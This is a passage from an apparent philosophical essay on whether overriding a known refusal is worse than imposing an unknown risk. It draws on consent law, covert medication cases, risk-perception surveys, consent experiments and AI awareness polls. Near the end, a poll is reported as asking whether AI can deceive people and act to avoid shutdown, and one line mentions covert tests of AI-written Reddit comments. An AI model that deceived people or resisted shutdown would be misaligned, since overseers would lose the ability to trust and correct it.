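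Some differences in proof do favour people who have actually refused. For negligence claims, the courts in *Cobbs* and *Canterbury* asked what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided. They did not want the claim to depend on the patient's own word that she would have declined, since by the trial she has been injured and may be bitter. A patient who would have declined for an eccentric reason might therefore lose. If she had declined beforehand for the same reason and the doctor had gone ahead, she would win in battery without having to show that the reason was a good one. The judges' stated reason for the prudent-person test concerns the reliability of evidence, so it would not apply if everyone knew for certain what Ben would have said.

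Practical reasons also influenced where the line between battery and negligence fell. Courts in Pennsylvania and Ohio had treated a failure to warn as battery, and the California court admitted that the question was close. It noted that a doctor's malpractice insurance might not cover battery, and that in a battery case he could not defend himself with expert evidence about what other doctors disclose. Battery is the more serious label, but it doesn't always help patients. In Washington, people had one year to sue for battery and three for negligence. The clerk's time ran from his twenty-first birthday, and he sued about two years later, too late for battery but in time for negligence.

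### A doctor who expected patients to say no

Nadine Montgomery, a diabetic woman in Scotland, was expecting a large baby. There was a 9 to 10 per cent chance that the baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. The chance of lasting damage to the nerves that serve the arm was about 1 in 500, and the chance of anything worse was lower still. Her doctor told her none of this, although Montgomery had said more than once that she was anxious about the delivery. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he suffered a catastrophic injury from lack of oxygen.

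In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that the doctor should have warned Montgomery and discussed a caesarean section. It too adopted the reasonable-patient standard, but added that doctors must disclose a risk if they know, or should know, that this particular patient would find it significant. The court took this addition from an Australian case about a woman already blind in one eye, for whom an operation's risk to the other eye mattered more than it would to most people.

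The doctor had kept quiet because she thought that most diabetic women would ask for a caesarean if they knew the risk, and that this would be against their interests. The same kind of strategic silence makes the firm's position awkward when it decides whether to write to Ben. The doctor's reason also counted against her in court, because Montgomery had to prove that she would have chosen a caesarean, and the doctor herself testified that she would have. But the legal wrong was still negligence, so Montgomery would have had no claim if the baby had been born safely, even though her doctor had withheld the information to prevent a choice she expected Montgomery to make.

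The judges said that the duty to warn protects a patient from risks she would have avoided had she known about them, and that it also reflects her entitlement to decide which risks to run. These points correspond to two of Ben's possible complaints, that he lost a chance to protect himself and that he lost his say. An earlier English case, *Chester v Afshar* (2004), had separated the two. A surgeon failed to mention a 1 to 2 per cent risk of serious harm from an operation on a patient's back, and the harm occurred. The patient could say only that, if warned, she would not have had the operation that day. A warning might therefore only have postponed the same risk, but a majority of the House of Lords still awarded her compensation, largely to give some effect to her right to choose. She still could not have claimed if she had not been injured.

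Doctors may withhold information if they reasonably believe that it would seriously damage the patient's health. But the court in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* said that doctors must not use this exception to keep a patient from making a choice they consider unwise, and the D.C. Circuit had said much the same in 1972. This limit counts against the firm using the exception to spare Ben a sleepless night. A patient may also tell her doctor that she would rather not hear about the risks, just as the resident asked the firm not to tell her about the tiny ones.

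### The card in the purse

Doctors may treat an unconscious patient without her consent if she needs treatment urgently. The Ontario Court of Appeal's *Malette v. Shulman* (1990) comes close to a real-life paired case, because the judges also considered what would have followed if one fact had been different.

In June 1979, an ambulance brought Georgette Malette, 57, to a hospital in Kirkland Lake, Ontario, after a car crash that killed her husband. She was unconscious and bleeding heavily. A nurse found a signed card in her purse, neither dated nor witnessed, which identified her as a Jehovah's Witness and asked that nobody give her blood under any circumstances. David Shulman, the doctor on duty, knew what the card said, but when her condition got worse, he gave her transfusions himself. Her daughter arrived about three hours after he started and told him to stop, but he continued.

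Malette recovered very well and sued. The trial judge found that Shulman had acted promptly, competently and from good motives, and may well have saved her life. The judge still held Shulman liable for battery and awarded Malette $20,000 for mental distress. Shulman appealed, arguing that the damages should be nominal and that he had good reason to doubt the card, because Malette might have changed her religion, signed under pressure from her family, or changed her mind if a doctor had told her she was about to die. The Ontario Court of Appeal ruled against him. It regarded these doubts as speculation, but said that real evidence against the card would have allowed him to treat her like any other emergency patient.

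The court also said that if there had been no card, Shulman could have given the blood without liability. The patient's injuries, the treatment and its benefits would have been the same, but his knowledge of her refusal made it a battery. The court explained that the law drops the requirement of consent in an emergency because it assumes a reasonable patient would want help, and that a doctor cannot assume this about someone who has told him otherwise. This reasoning is close to Enoch's view of hypothetical consent and the unconscious patient.

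The ruling strongly supports the idea that a known refusal matters in its own right, but it has two limits as a comparison between Ana and Ben. First, Malette was unconscious, so she was unaware of the transfusion whether or not she had a card. Second, the difference lay in what her doctor knew about her wishes. If the nurse had never opened the purse, the doctor would have had the same defence as if the card didn't exist. The case is therefore evidence about Ben with and without a standing objection at least as much as it is about Ana and Ben.

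The other limit is that emergency treatment is for the patient's own good, and the firm's test is not done for that reason. The firm therefore has no emergency permission that Ana's letter could take away. Malette's card did take away such a permission, so it is more like the dinner guest's request to shut the dog in the kitchen.

In negligence, Malette would have recovered nothing, because the transfusion did her no physical harm. The $20,000 she received in battery compensated her for the mental and emotional suffering that the transfusion caused, so it does not measure the wrong of ignoring her refusal.

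### Hidden medicine and forced medicine

When a patient lacks the capacity to decide and refuses a drug she needs, staff can sometimes hide it in her food without her knowing, or hold her down and inject it while she is aware and able to protest. English law has no general ranking of the two methods, though the choice between them seems to be a direct test of whether it is worse to deceive someone or to overpower her.

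Treatment without consent is a battery at common law unless something else makes it lawful, as Doughty Street Chambers' *Covert medication of persons lacking capacity* notes. For adults in England and Wales who lack capacity, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 allows treatment in their best interests. The Act gives no express power to medicate people covertly, and it permits restraint only if it is necessary to prevent harm to the person and proportionate to that harm. In guidance for care homes, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence tells staff not to hide medicine from residents who have the capacity to decide about it. A competent person can therefore refuse both medicine hidden in food and an injection.

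Judges have repeatedly called covert medication a serious interference with a person's right to respect for private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Covert medication and deprivation of liberty* quotes a judge who held in 2016 that review is an essential safeguard, in the case of a 92-year-old woman with dementia whose carers were secretly giving her thyroxine and diazepam. In *An NHS Trust v XB & Ors*, a man refused medication for high blood pressure because his mental illness kept him from accepting that he had the condition. Without the medication, he might have died. His family accepted that covert treatment might be necessary in an emergency, but they wanted a court to consider it so that someone would represent him. A person who doesn't know about a treatment cannot challenge it, so someone else must be able to challenge it for them.

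University Hospital Southampton's *Covert treatment* compares hidden medication with forced injection. A doctor had secretly treated a patient for what turned out to be epilepsy, and the patient's episodes of disturbed behaviour stopped. Regulators accepted that this was lawful, but the hospital's governors still wanted the doctor to promise never to do it again. The document drily suggests that the governors may have preferred a compulsory injection while staff held the patient down. Hidden medication spares patients the fear and pain that a forced injection can cause, but a patient who knows about the injection can at least complain.

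The longest recent case of covert medication also involved repeated refusals. According to the Court of Appeal's *Re A (Covert Medication)* (2024), A, a young woman, had a mild learning disability, autism, epilepsy and a condition that prevented puberty without hormone treatment, which she refused. A judge found that her mother had failed to encourage her to take it or had actively discouraged her, and in 2019 ordered her move to a care home, where she still refused. From December 2020, with the court's permission, staff offered her the tablets every day and, when she said no, crushed them into her food.

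A was in both Ana's position and Ben's. She knew about the drug and had refused it hundreds of times, but she didn't know that she was taking it. The court also held closed hearings without her mother, who did not know for two years that A was receiving the hormones. When Mr Justice Poole took over the case in 2022, he wrote that nobody at those hearings had dissented, so there had been no prospect of an appeal court reviewing the decision. An injection that A openly fought would probably not have stayed secret for so long.

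By then A had gone through puberty, which is irreversible, so most of the benefit was secure. Poole thought the covert treatment could not continue long term, but that stopping it at once would be against her interests. In 2024 he ordered the staff to stop and to tell A what they had done, and he allowed her to go home. The law firm Mills & Reeve quotes his remark that the treatment came "at a heavy price in terms of infringement with A's human rights". The local authority and A's court-appointed representative appealed, and Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Where every option is problematic* reports that they lost.

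A went home in July 2024. Martin (2024), a clinical psychologist who observed the final hearing that October, reports that A was by then taking the hormones by choice, although a blood test during an illness in September had not shown the expected level. The lawyer for A's mother told the court that the mother had got A to take the tablets within a day, after others had tried for five years. But by 2024 A was living where she wanted to and the treatment was only for maintenance, so her taking the tablets then does not show that the deception had been unnecessary. Martin writes that nobody will ever know how other approaches would have turned out.

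Because A lacked capacity, her case can't settle the comparison between two competent neighbours. It does show that a court can decline to treat a patient's refusal as decisive, even when she repeats it every day for years, and still feel obliged to tell her the truth in the end. In another case, described on the legal blog Suesspicious Minds, Mr Justice Mostyn had to decide whether staff could actively deceive a woman about her medication. He doubted that this was morally much different from merely keeping the truth from her. If he was right, it matters little whether the firm lies to Ben about the test or just hides it from him.

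### Knowing about a risk and accepting it

Outside medicine, people who cause an injury sometimes defend themselves by arguing that the victim assumed the risk. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), an influential summary of American law, limits this defence to victims who knew of the risk, appreciated how serious it was and accepted it voluntarily. The firm couldn't use this defence against Ben, because he had never heard of the risk.

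It would have little more success against Ana. In *Smith v Baker* (1891), a workman was drilling into rock while a crane swung stones over his head. He knew about the danger but stayed in the job, and one day a stone fell on him. The House of Lords held that staying on with this knowledge did not by itself show that he had agreed to bear the risk. Lawyers say that the Latin maxim behind the defence refers to a person who is willing, not one who merely knows. The resident who read the firm's letter and put it in a drawer is in the workman's position.

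The *Restatement* also covers the case where Ana could have escaped on a bus but stayed in her kitchen. A person does not accept a risk voluntarily if, because of someone else's wrongful conduct, her only reasonable way to avoid it is to give up a right that the wrongdoer may not take from her. Ana has a right to be at home, so the firm can't claim that she consented by staying. A court might still reduce her compensation if it thought she had been careless of her own safety, so ignoring a warning may weaken a person's claim even when it falls far short of consent.

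Awareness makes a sharper difference in the tort of assault, which means causing someone to expect immediate and unwanted contact. The roulette player commits assault against the victim who is awake and sees the revolver, but not against the sleeper who never finds out. The tort protects people from fear, so this rule does not imply that the sleeper has suffered a lesser wrong in other respects. Criminal law can cover the sleeper's case, since many American states punish people who recklessly put others in danger of death, whether or not the others notice.

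Legal authorities disagree about when a person who doesn't know they are confined has been falsely imprisoned. The *Restatement* requires that the victim either know of the confinement or be harmed by it. In *Murray v Ministry of Defence* (1988), the House of Lords held that English law has no such requirement, but that a victim who neither knew of the confinement nor was harmed by it can normally expect only nominal damages.

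### Research on people who cannot answer

Medical research usually requires the informed consent of everyone who takes part. This would rule out most trials of treatments for severe bleeding or cardiac arrest, because the patients can't give consent and their relatives may be hours away. In 1996, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created an exception (21 CFR 50.24).

The exception applies only if the patients' condition is life-threatening and the available treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory. Taking part must offer them a prospect of direct benefit, and there must be no practicable way to do the research with consent. Before the trial begins, the researchers must consult representatives of the communities the patients will come from and publicly disclose the study's plans, risks and expected benefits. Afterwards they must publish the results. If they can't reach anyone with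 legal authority to decide for a patient, they must try to contact a family member while there is still time and ask whether that person objects. They must also tell the patient about the trial as soon as they can, and the patient may leave it.

A town meeting can't consent to an experiment on behalf of a resident who stayed at home, and the regulation doesn't treat community consultation as consent. The meeting gives people a chance to point out problems, and the publicity gives those who would refuse a chance to say so before an emergency.

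A trial of PolyHeme, a blood substitute made by the American company Northfield Laboratories, strained this system. Ambulance crews gave either PolyHeme or salt water to injured patients in shock from loss of blood. The trial enrolled 714 patients at 29 trauma centres. Moore and colleagues reported in 2009 that 13.4 per cent of the PolyHeme group died within 30 days, compared with 9.6 per cent of the others, a difference that could have been due to chance. The FDA never approved PolyHeme.

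Residents who did not want to take part could ask for a bracelet, and ambulance crews would leave out anyone wearing one. It worked like Malette's card, but only for people who had heard of the trial and were willing to wear a bracelet for years in case they were injured. To illustrate with invented percentages, if 10 per cent of people would decline such a trial and 5 per cent hear of it, about 71 of 714 eligible patients would have declined if asked, but only about 4 of those 71 would have known that they could get a bracelet. An opt-out of this kind respects the objections that reach the researchers but does almost nothing for other people who would object. University of Zurich researchers did not offer even this to the Reddit users on whom they secretly tested AI-written comments.

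The main criticism of the trial concerned treatment in hospital, where patients in the PolyHeme group could go on receiving it for up to 12 hours while the others could have real blood. In a 2006 open letter to the committees that review research, the bioethicists Ken Kipnis, Nancy King and Robert Nelson argued that because blood is a satisfactory treatment, this part of the trial did not meet the conditions for going without consent. On their view, even a patient who was unaware of the trial, with no bracelet and no objection, had a serious complaint, because the researchers had withheld a standard treatment from her without asking.

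The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, last revised in October 2024, gives more weight to a refusal than most rules do. When someone can't give informed consent, researchers need permission from that person's legal representative. If the person can express a view, researchers must also seek their agreement and should respect their dissent. A man with advanced dementia can't authorise a blood test for research, but he can stop it by pulling his arm away, even if his daughter has signed the form. Under American rules on research with children, a child's failure to object does not count as agreement. However, a review committee can allow the research to proceed without the child's agreement if it offers an important benefit that is available only through the research.

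### Where refusal decides and where it does not

In emergency treatment and emergency research, doctors may sometimes act for someone's benefit when they don't know what she wants, but usually not once they learn that she refuses. Doctors can defer to refusals in this way because, unlike the firm, they can leave one person out and carry on with the rest.

Even in medicine, a competent person's refusal can sometimes be overridden. In England, doctors may treat a detained psychiatric patient for her mental disorder even if she is competent and refuses, subject to safeguards such as an independent second opinion for longer courses of medication. The Ontario Court of Appeal accepted that the state may sometimes make people undergo medical procedures to protect other people's health. In such cases the authorities have a reason other than the patient's own benefit, and they override her openly,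 under rules about who may do so and how she can appeal.

Secrecy seems to require more justification than openness in some of these settings. The Open Justice Court of Protection Project's *Covert medication of persons lacking capacity* (2023) describes guidance that a serious interference with someone's rights should very probably go before a court even if everyone concerned for her welfare agrees. The guidance does not list covert medication among its examples, but judges have classed it as such an interference.

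When a risk falls on a whole population, lawmakers often protect people who are unaware of it more than people who object to it. California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, forbids businesses to knowingly expose people to listed chemicals that cause cancer or birth defects without first giving a clear and reasonable warning. For chemicals that cause cancer, businesses must warn people if lifetime exposure would cause more than one extra case per 100,000 people exposed. Once a business has given the warning, a neighbour who objects cannot use this law to stop the exposure.

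This reverses the order that Malette's card might suggest. The difference is probably due in large part to the veto problem, which a duty to warn avoids. Proposition 65 is therefore weak evidence that Californians consider Ben's exposure worse in itself, and much better evidence that telling people is the easier duty to enforce.

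## How people judge the two in experiments and studies of risk perception

Californians who voted for Proposition 65 voted for warnings, but we can't tell from their votes how they would have compared Ana with Ben. Researchers have studied attitudes to imposed risk more directly by looking at the dangers people already live with, or by asking people to rate hazards or judge short stories about consent.

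### An estimate from accident figures

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), Chauncey Starr, an engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, estimated the deaths per hour of exposure for several activities and put a money value on the benefit of each, based for example on what participants spent. He called an activity voluntary if people weigh its risk by their own values, as skiers do, and involuntary if some controlling body decides for them, as with electric power. He concluded that, for the same benefit, the public accepts voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones. He also thought that the accepted risk grows roughly with the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit would make about eight times the risk acceptable.

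If the ratio is right, the firm's test looks very bad. People who would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of death for some benefit when they made the choice themselves would accept only a 1 in 10 million chance for the same benefit when somebody else made it. But the ratio compares voluntary risks with involuntary ones. Ana and Ben both faced the risk involuntarily, as did neighbours who would gladly have agreed to it, so the ratio doesn't help rank the two cases.

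Starr's method also has a fault that matters particularly for Ben, which is that it can mistake ignorance of a risk for acceptance. The method assumes that society has found an acceptable balance of risk and benefit by trial and error, so current death rates show what people accept. Starr counted about four deaths a year for each million-kilowatt power station, and the figure then served as a standard for nuclear plants. But people may live with a risk because they have never heard of it or because nobody listens when they object. If the firm ran its test every year for 20 years without telling anyone, the deaths would enter the town's statistics, and the method would count them as accepted even though Ben didn't know of the risk and the firm had ignored Ana's refusal.

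Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, commented on the relationships Starr had drawn between risk and benefit. They also mentioned psychometric surveys, which ask people to put numbers on their attitudes, as another way to find out what a society prefers.

### Ratings of 30 hazards

The best-known survey of this kind is *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues. Members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands judged 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Fox-Glassman and Weber closely repeated the study in *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016). In August 2013, they recruited 83 people in the United States through an online labour market and dropped eight who had not been reading the instructions.

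In the repetition, 33 of the remaining 75 people judged how likely each hazard was to kill, and 42 judged how much it benefited society. They gave the lowest item a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion. Everyone then said whether each risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer or riskier the activity should be. Finally, they rated every hazard on nine seven-point scales, including one for whether people take on the risk voluntarily and one for how precisely the people exposed to the risk know it.

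The researchers used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying factors that could explain why some ratings rise and fall together. A scale's "loading" on a factor is the correlation between the two, from −1 to 1. In 1978, voluntariness and knowledge loaded on the same factor, at 0.89 and 0.88. Researchers later called this factor "unknown risk" and the other one "dread". In 2013, knowledge still loaded almost entirely on unknown risk, at 0.98 compared with 0.03 on dread, but voluntariness loaded about equally on the two, at 0.64 and 0.65.

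Later summaries separate not choosing a risk from not knowing about it more cleanly than either data set does. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a review, places "involuntary" under dread and "unknown" under familiarity. *Public Perceptions of Contentious Risk*, about a Dutch scare over rubber granulate, also lists involuntary risks under dread and risks unknown to the exposed under the other dimension. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* mentions a third, repeatedly found factor, the number of people exposed. Slovic's own studies in the 1980s had already moved involuntariness towards dread. But the original 1978 ratings are evidence against the claim that people see not choosing and not knowing as different features of a risk.

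Factor analysis of the 1978 ratings shows which features go together across a list of hazards, but it doesn't prove that people confuse the two. Height and weight also tend to go together, and people can still tell them apart. In 2013, the correlation between the two scales was 0.64, so each accounted for about 41 per cent of the variation in the other (0.64 squared). The 1978 loadings imply a correlation of about 0.77. Many hazards that people don't choose are also ones they know little about, and a different list of hazards might have given a different result.

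Some hazards on the list do separate the two features, as these average ratings from 2013 show:

| Hazard | Voluntariness (7 = involuntary) | Knowledge of those exposed (7 = not known) | Perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 1.66 | 1.79 | 56 |
| Contraceptives | 1.92 | 4.04 | 17 |
| Nuclear power | 5.08 | 3.59 | 64 |
| Pesticides | 4.57 | 4.41 | 31 |
| Food colouring | 3.47 | 5.04 | 17 |

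Respondents evidently distinguished between whether people choose a risk and whether they know about it. They thought that people choose both to smoke and to use contraceptives, but that smokers know much more about the risks than contraceptive users do. They considered nuclear power the least voluntary of the 30 hazards and food colouring the least known to the people exposed to it.

Ratings of nuclear power and food colouring are a poor guide to how people would judge Ana's and Ben's cases, because respondents were judging how likely a hazard was to kill, not how badly anyone had behaved. Fox-Glassman and Weber report figures that seem to put Ana's case first. With the other scales held constant, each step towards "involuntary" raised the perceived risk by 10.2 points, while each step towards "not known" lowered it by 17.3. But respondents may have thought that people know little about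 food colouring because it so rarely hurts anyone. The estimates are also fragile because they rest on 30 hazards and nine overlapping scales, and in 1978 voluntariness had almost no correlation with perceived risk (0.08).

A more basic obstacle is that the voluntariness scale doesn't measure whether anyone has refused the risk. A hazard can score 7 because people object to it, because nobody asked them, or because they have no alternative. Ana and Ben would probably get the same score on this scale and differ only on the other scale.

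The surveys cast some doubt on Starr. In 1978, people tolerated somewhat more risk from hazards they thought beneficial, with correlations of 0.42 and 0.31 in the two groups, but by 2013 this relationship had disappeared. In the 2013 survey, less voluntary hazards tended to be less controllable, with a correlation of −0.80 between the voluntariness and control scales. A society that seems to dislike involuntary risks may therefore partly dislike risks that people can't control by skill or care. That dislike would apply equally to Ana and Ben, since neither could do anything about the evening test.

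### Perceptions of risk from AI

Research on how people perceive AI risks uses some of the same methods, but it often measures general worry or willingness to use a product. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), based on an American survey, asked how concerned people were about eight possible results of further AI development, on a scale from 1 to 7. Its other main questions were whether they supported that development, whether the benefits outweighed the risks, and what effects they expected on people and society. A score of 7 could come from someone who objects to a risk she knows she bears, or from someone who worries about people who don't know they bear it.

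*Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) focuses on students. Participants rated 12 named AI risks, then rated ten concrete scenarios for perceived risk and for their willingness to adopt the system. Asking about willingness to adopt suits a person who decides whether to use a system, but it fits less well when a practitioner uses the system and the danger falls on someone else, as in the contrast Paaßen and colleagues draw. That other person may never have the chance to adopt or refuse it.

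Averages can also hide disagreement. If half the public cared mostly about secrecy and the other half mostly about ignored objections, the average respondent would appear to care moderately about both. Fox-Glassman and Weber acknowledge this weakness in their own data. Latent class analysis, which sorts people into groups by their pattern of answers, could expose such a split. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association* (2026) applies this method to a national panel run by the Pew Research Center, but it relates the groups to worries about driving safety rather than to consent.

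A small study bears more directly on what unaware people would say if informed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked 89 people at Harvard University how likely they thought an existential catastrophe from AI was, before and after an event on the subject. The average estimate rose by 6 percentage points. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it, and those who had known less about the subject tended to raise theirs more.

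Before the event, people who knew little about the subject gave similar estimates to people who knew a lot, so a survey then would not have revealed that the two groups would respond differently to new information. The firm would face the same problem if it tried to predict Ben's answer from his present attitude to industrial tests, or from the answers of neighbours who already follow such tests. The Harvard result is only suggestive, because the audience had presumably come out of interest and the mood in the room may have mattered as much as the information. A person can also raise her estimate of a risk and still be willing to bear it.

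### When people think someone has consented

Experiments on consent address the moral question more directly. In *Commonsense Consent* (2020), the legal scholar Roseanna Sommers gave Americans short stories in which a person agrees to something only because someone has lied to her about a point she has said would decide the matter. Most philosophers and courts would consider such an agreement invalid. Respondents rated whether the person had consented on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much").

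In one story, Marvin will have surgery on his ankle only if his insurance covers it. His surgeon knows that it won't, but tells him that it will, and Marvin agrees. The average consent rating from 97 respondents was 67, and 35 per cent gave the full 100. Ratings were higher for a man who lets police search his flat after they lie about what they are looking for (82), and for people who buy a house after the seller lies about termites (73). When Sommers gave five of the stories to a nationally representative sample, most respondents again saw consent in each one.

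They could still think that the liars had acted wrongly. In a story about a man who hides his marriage from a woman who refuses to sleep with married men, the average consent rating was 77, but respondents also rated his conduct 85 out of 100 for wrongness. So whether people said that the firm lacked consent from both Ana and Ben or from only one of them, we would still have to ask whose treatment they considered worse.

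In two of the stories, a man with HIV lies about it to a woman who then agrees to sleep with him. He infects her in one version and not in the other. Average consent ratings were 49 and 54, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So respondents' views on consent didn't seem to depend much on whether the risk turned into harm, as one would hope if people can wrong each other by imposing a risk that never leads to harm. Although both averages were near the midpoint, respondents disagreed strongly, and many gave very high or very low ratings.

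### Deceiving someone compared with ignoring a refusal

Sommers then compared deceived agreement with an open refusal. Emily will let her boyfriend John wake her with sex only if he has tested negative for Zika, which can spread through sex. In one version, John admits that he hasn't had the test and she says no. In the other, he claims to be clean and she says yes. In both, he is untested and wakes her with sex the next morning. The chance of infection is the same, and so is what Emily would want if she knew the truth.

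The 101 respondents judged John more leniently when he had lied. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement that what happened was consensual averaged 4.80 after the lie and 2.63 after the refusal. Their agreement that he should be punished for penetrating her against her wishes averaged 3.54 after the lie and 4.88 after the refusal. Sommers worried that readers might imagine a struggle in the refusal version, so she also tested a case in which the victim was under anaesthetic in both versions.

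In this case, Sophia is about to have surgery on one ankle, and her surgeon offers to correct a bunion on her other foot during the same operation. She wants this only if her insurance pays. In one version, the surgeon tells her truthfully that it won't, and she refuses; in the other, he lies and she agrees. He corrects the bunion in both. The average consent rating was 42 after the lie and 8 after the refusal. Respondents agreed more strongly that he should be punished for operating against her wishes when she had refused (6.18 on the seven-point scale) than when he had deceived her (5.04).

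These results give some support to the view that overriding Ana is worse. But when Sommers asked whether the surgeon should be punished, without naming an offence, she found no statistically significant difference between the versions. Respondents wanted more punishment for lying in one case and more for operating in the other. When respondents voted as jurors on whether he had committed battery, 60 per cent said yes after the lie and 69 per cent after the refusal, which was also not a significant difference. Perhaps they thought the surgeon had behaved about as badly in both versions but in different ways.

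That reading needs caution because each group had only about 50 people. A study of that size has a good chance of detecting only differences of roughly half a standard deviation or more, and the observed difference in overall punishment was 0.23 of a standard deviation. If the true difference is that size, Sommers would have needed about 300 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

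Sophia's position after the lie is also not quite the same as Ben's. She said yes after her surgeon lied to her, whereas Ben said nothing and, in the matched case, the firm tried to tell him the truth. Sommers's comparison shows that people give some moral weight to a "yes" even when a lie produced it, and Ben gave no "yes" that could count against him. A patient whose surgeon corrected her bunion while she was asleep, without ever mentioning it and knowing that she would have refused, would be more like Ben. People might judge this surgeon as harshly as one who ignored a refusal, or more harshly, because he never asked.

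### Why a lie seems to leave consent in place

Sommers also compared a lie with a threat. Kevin gets Ann to sleep with him either by denying that he is married or by threatening to reveal an embarrassing secret. The average consent rating was 76 for the lie and 31 for the threat, although people in a pilot survey had rated lying about being married and threatening to spread a secret as almost equally wrong, at 92 and 91. Many respondents explained that Ann still had a choice when she was deceived but not when she was threatened. They seemed to think consent depends more on being free to refuse than on knowing the facts.

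If so, they would probably say that neither Ana nor Ben consented, since the firm would have gone ahead whatever either of them said. The threat also differs from the firm's treatment of Ana, because Kevin makes Ann give in, while Ana never gives in. The experiment shows that people treat ignorance and lack of choice differently when someone says yes. It is less informative about people who say no or say nothing.

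Sommers considers several explanations for the leniency towards lies. Some respondents blamed the deceived person for being gullible, but they could as easily have blamed Ann for telling Kevin her secret. Respondents may also have looked at whether the person wholeheartedly wanted to go ahead, as a deceived person does at the time. But they didn't excuse every lie that made someone willing. Sommers compared lies about a man's marriage, his HIV status and his identity (he poses as his twin brother), and in at least one of these cases respondents didn't see the woman's agreement as consent, however willing she was.

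She concludes that people distinguish lies about the essence of an activity from lies about something incidental to it. Suppose a resident signs a form for a noise test, and the firm releases a toxin instead. On this account, most people would say the resident never consented to the toxin. If the form described the toxin correctly but the firm lied about giving its profits to the local school, many would say the resident did consent. A lie about the size of the risk, such as giving it as 1 in 1,000,000 when it is 1 in 10,000, is harder to classify, and people might disagree about it as they did about HIV.

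The explanation would be circular if we could find out what is essential only by asking which lies defeat consent. Sommers (2023), in *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation*, looks for an independent measure in how people describe actions. She finds that one linguistic test, the "by" test, predicts judgements of consent, while another, the "basically doing" test, does not. This gives the idea of essence some support, though the second result suggests that what counts as essential is narrower than people's general sense of what someone is basically doing.

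### From what people think to what is worse

An experiment comparing Ana and Ben would need to keep the risk, the firm's motive and both residents' wishes the same. It would also need the silent resident with the letter in her drawer, to separate the effect of Ana's refusal from the effect of her knowledge. Ideally, some people would judge only one resident's case and others would see all of them side by side, because people who see Ana and Ben together may decide that consistency requires equal ratings, even if Ana's case would have angered them more on its own.

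The results could count against some philosophical claims. Smith assumes that everyone agrees it is wrong to play roulette on a sleeper, and a survey could show that some people disagree. If most people saw no difference between the cases, particularly after understanding them and thinking about them, someone who says that Ana obviously has the greater complaint would have to explain why. But agreement among respondents wouldn't prove them right. If the standard view of consent is correct, most of the people who judged Marvin's case were mistaken about it. Sommers does not argue that the law should follow popular opinion.

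She thinks the results matter because laypeople sit on juries and are also the victims of deception. Someone who was lied to but believes her agreement was still valid may not complain. A firm that got signatures with a false figure might hear few objections even after the truth came out, because some of the residents who signed would think they had given up their right to object.

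## Who knows of AI risks and who objects

In the town, we could stipulate that Ana had refused the test and that Ben had never heard of it. With AI-imposed risks, we have to find out how many people are in each position, and the main evidence is surveys. It is easy to read too much into these, because someone can know that AI exists without knowing of any way it might harm her. She can also know of a possible harm without worrying about it, or worry about AI in general without objecting to anything a company does. She is like Ana only if she knows of a risk and objects to bearing it.

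### Who has heard of AI

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports surveys that the Pew Research Center ran in 25 countries. Pew questioned 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025, and 5,023 American adults that June. It first described AI in one sentence, as something that learns tasks people typically do, and then asked whether respondents had "heard or read a lot, a little, or nothing at all about artificial intelligence". Across the countries, a median of 34 per cent had heard or read a lot, 47 per cent a little and 14 per cent nothing.

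Countries differ widely around these medians. In the United States, 5 per cent of adults had heard nothing about AI, compared with 34 per cent in South Africa and 49 per cent in Kenya. In India, 35 per cent had heard nothing and another 19 per cent gave no answer. The share who had heard a lot was higher in countries with higher income per person, with a correlation of 0.81. Awareness also rises with internet use. Pew Research Center's *AI awareness around the world* (2025) reports that in Poland, for example, 68 per cent of people who are online almost constantly had heard a lot about AI, compared with 26 per cent of everyone else. A company that announces a risk on its website will therefore tend not to reach the people who know least.

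The same surveys asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life" made people feel. About 90 per cent of Kenyans answered, although 49 per cent had heard nothing about AI. If Pew asked everyone both questions, as its tables suggest, at least 39 per cent of Kenyan adults expressed a feeling about something they had first heard of in the survey. Having an opinion about AI therefore does not prove that a person was already aware of it.

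Almost all adults in the United States have now heard of AI. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 adults between 17 and 23 February 2026, "How much have you heard or read about artificial intelligence (AI)?" Forty-eight per cent had heard a lot, 48 per cent a little and 3 per cent nothing. In December 2022, 15 per cent had heard nothing. The true figure for 2026 may be higher, because people who join survey panels may follow the news more than people who don't. Pew weights its results to match the population, but its cumulative response rate, which accounts for everyone lost since recruitment, was only 3 per cent. These surveys also leave out children, who bear many of the same risks.

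### Knowing of AI and knowing of a risk

Someone can have heard of AI without knowing its risks, just as Ben may well have known about the factory next door without knowing about the evening test. In the February survey, 13 per cent of Americans had heard nothing about chatbots such as ChatGPT, over four times as many as had heard nothing about AI. When Pew Research Center asked for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29 per cent of respondents named chatbots, 8 per cent robots or science fiction, and 1 per cent scams, fraud or impersonation. People know about more than the first thing they think of, but someone who has "heard a lot" about AI may have heard mostly about uses such as writing emails.

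One poll, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), tested people's knowledge of what AI can do. The polling firm asked 2,000 American adults online, between 29 September and 5 October 2025, which of 16 things AI could already do. Just under half correctly said that AI could deceive people, and even fewer that it could act to avoid a shutdown. Much of the worry about losing control of AI concerns these two abilities. So perhaps half of American adults didn't know about them, though nearly all had heard of AI.

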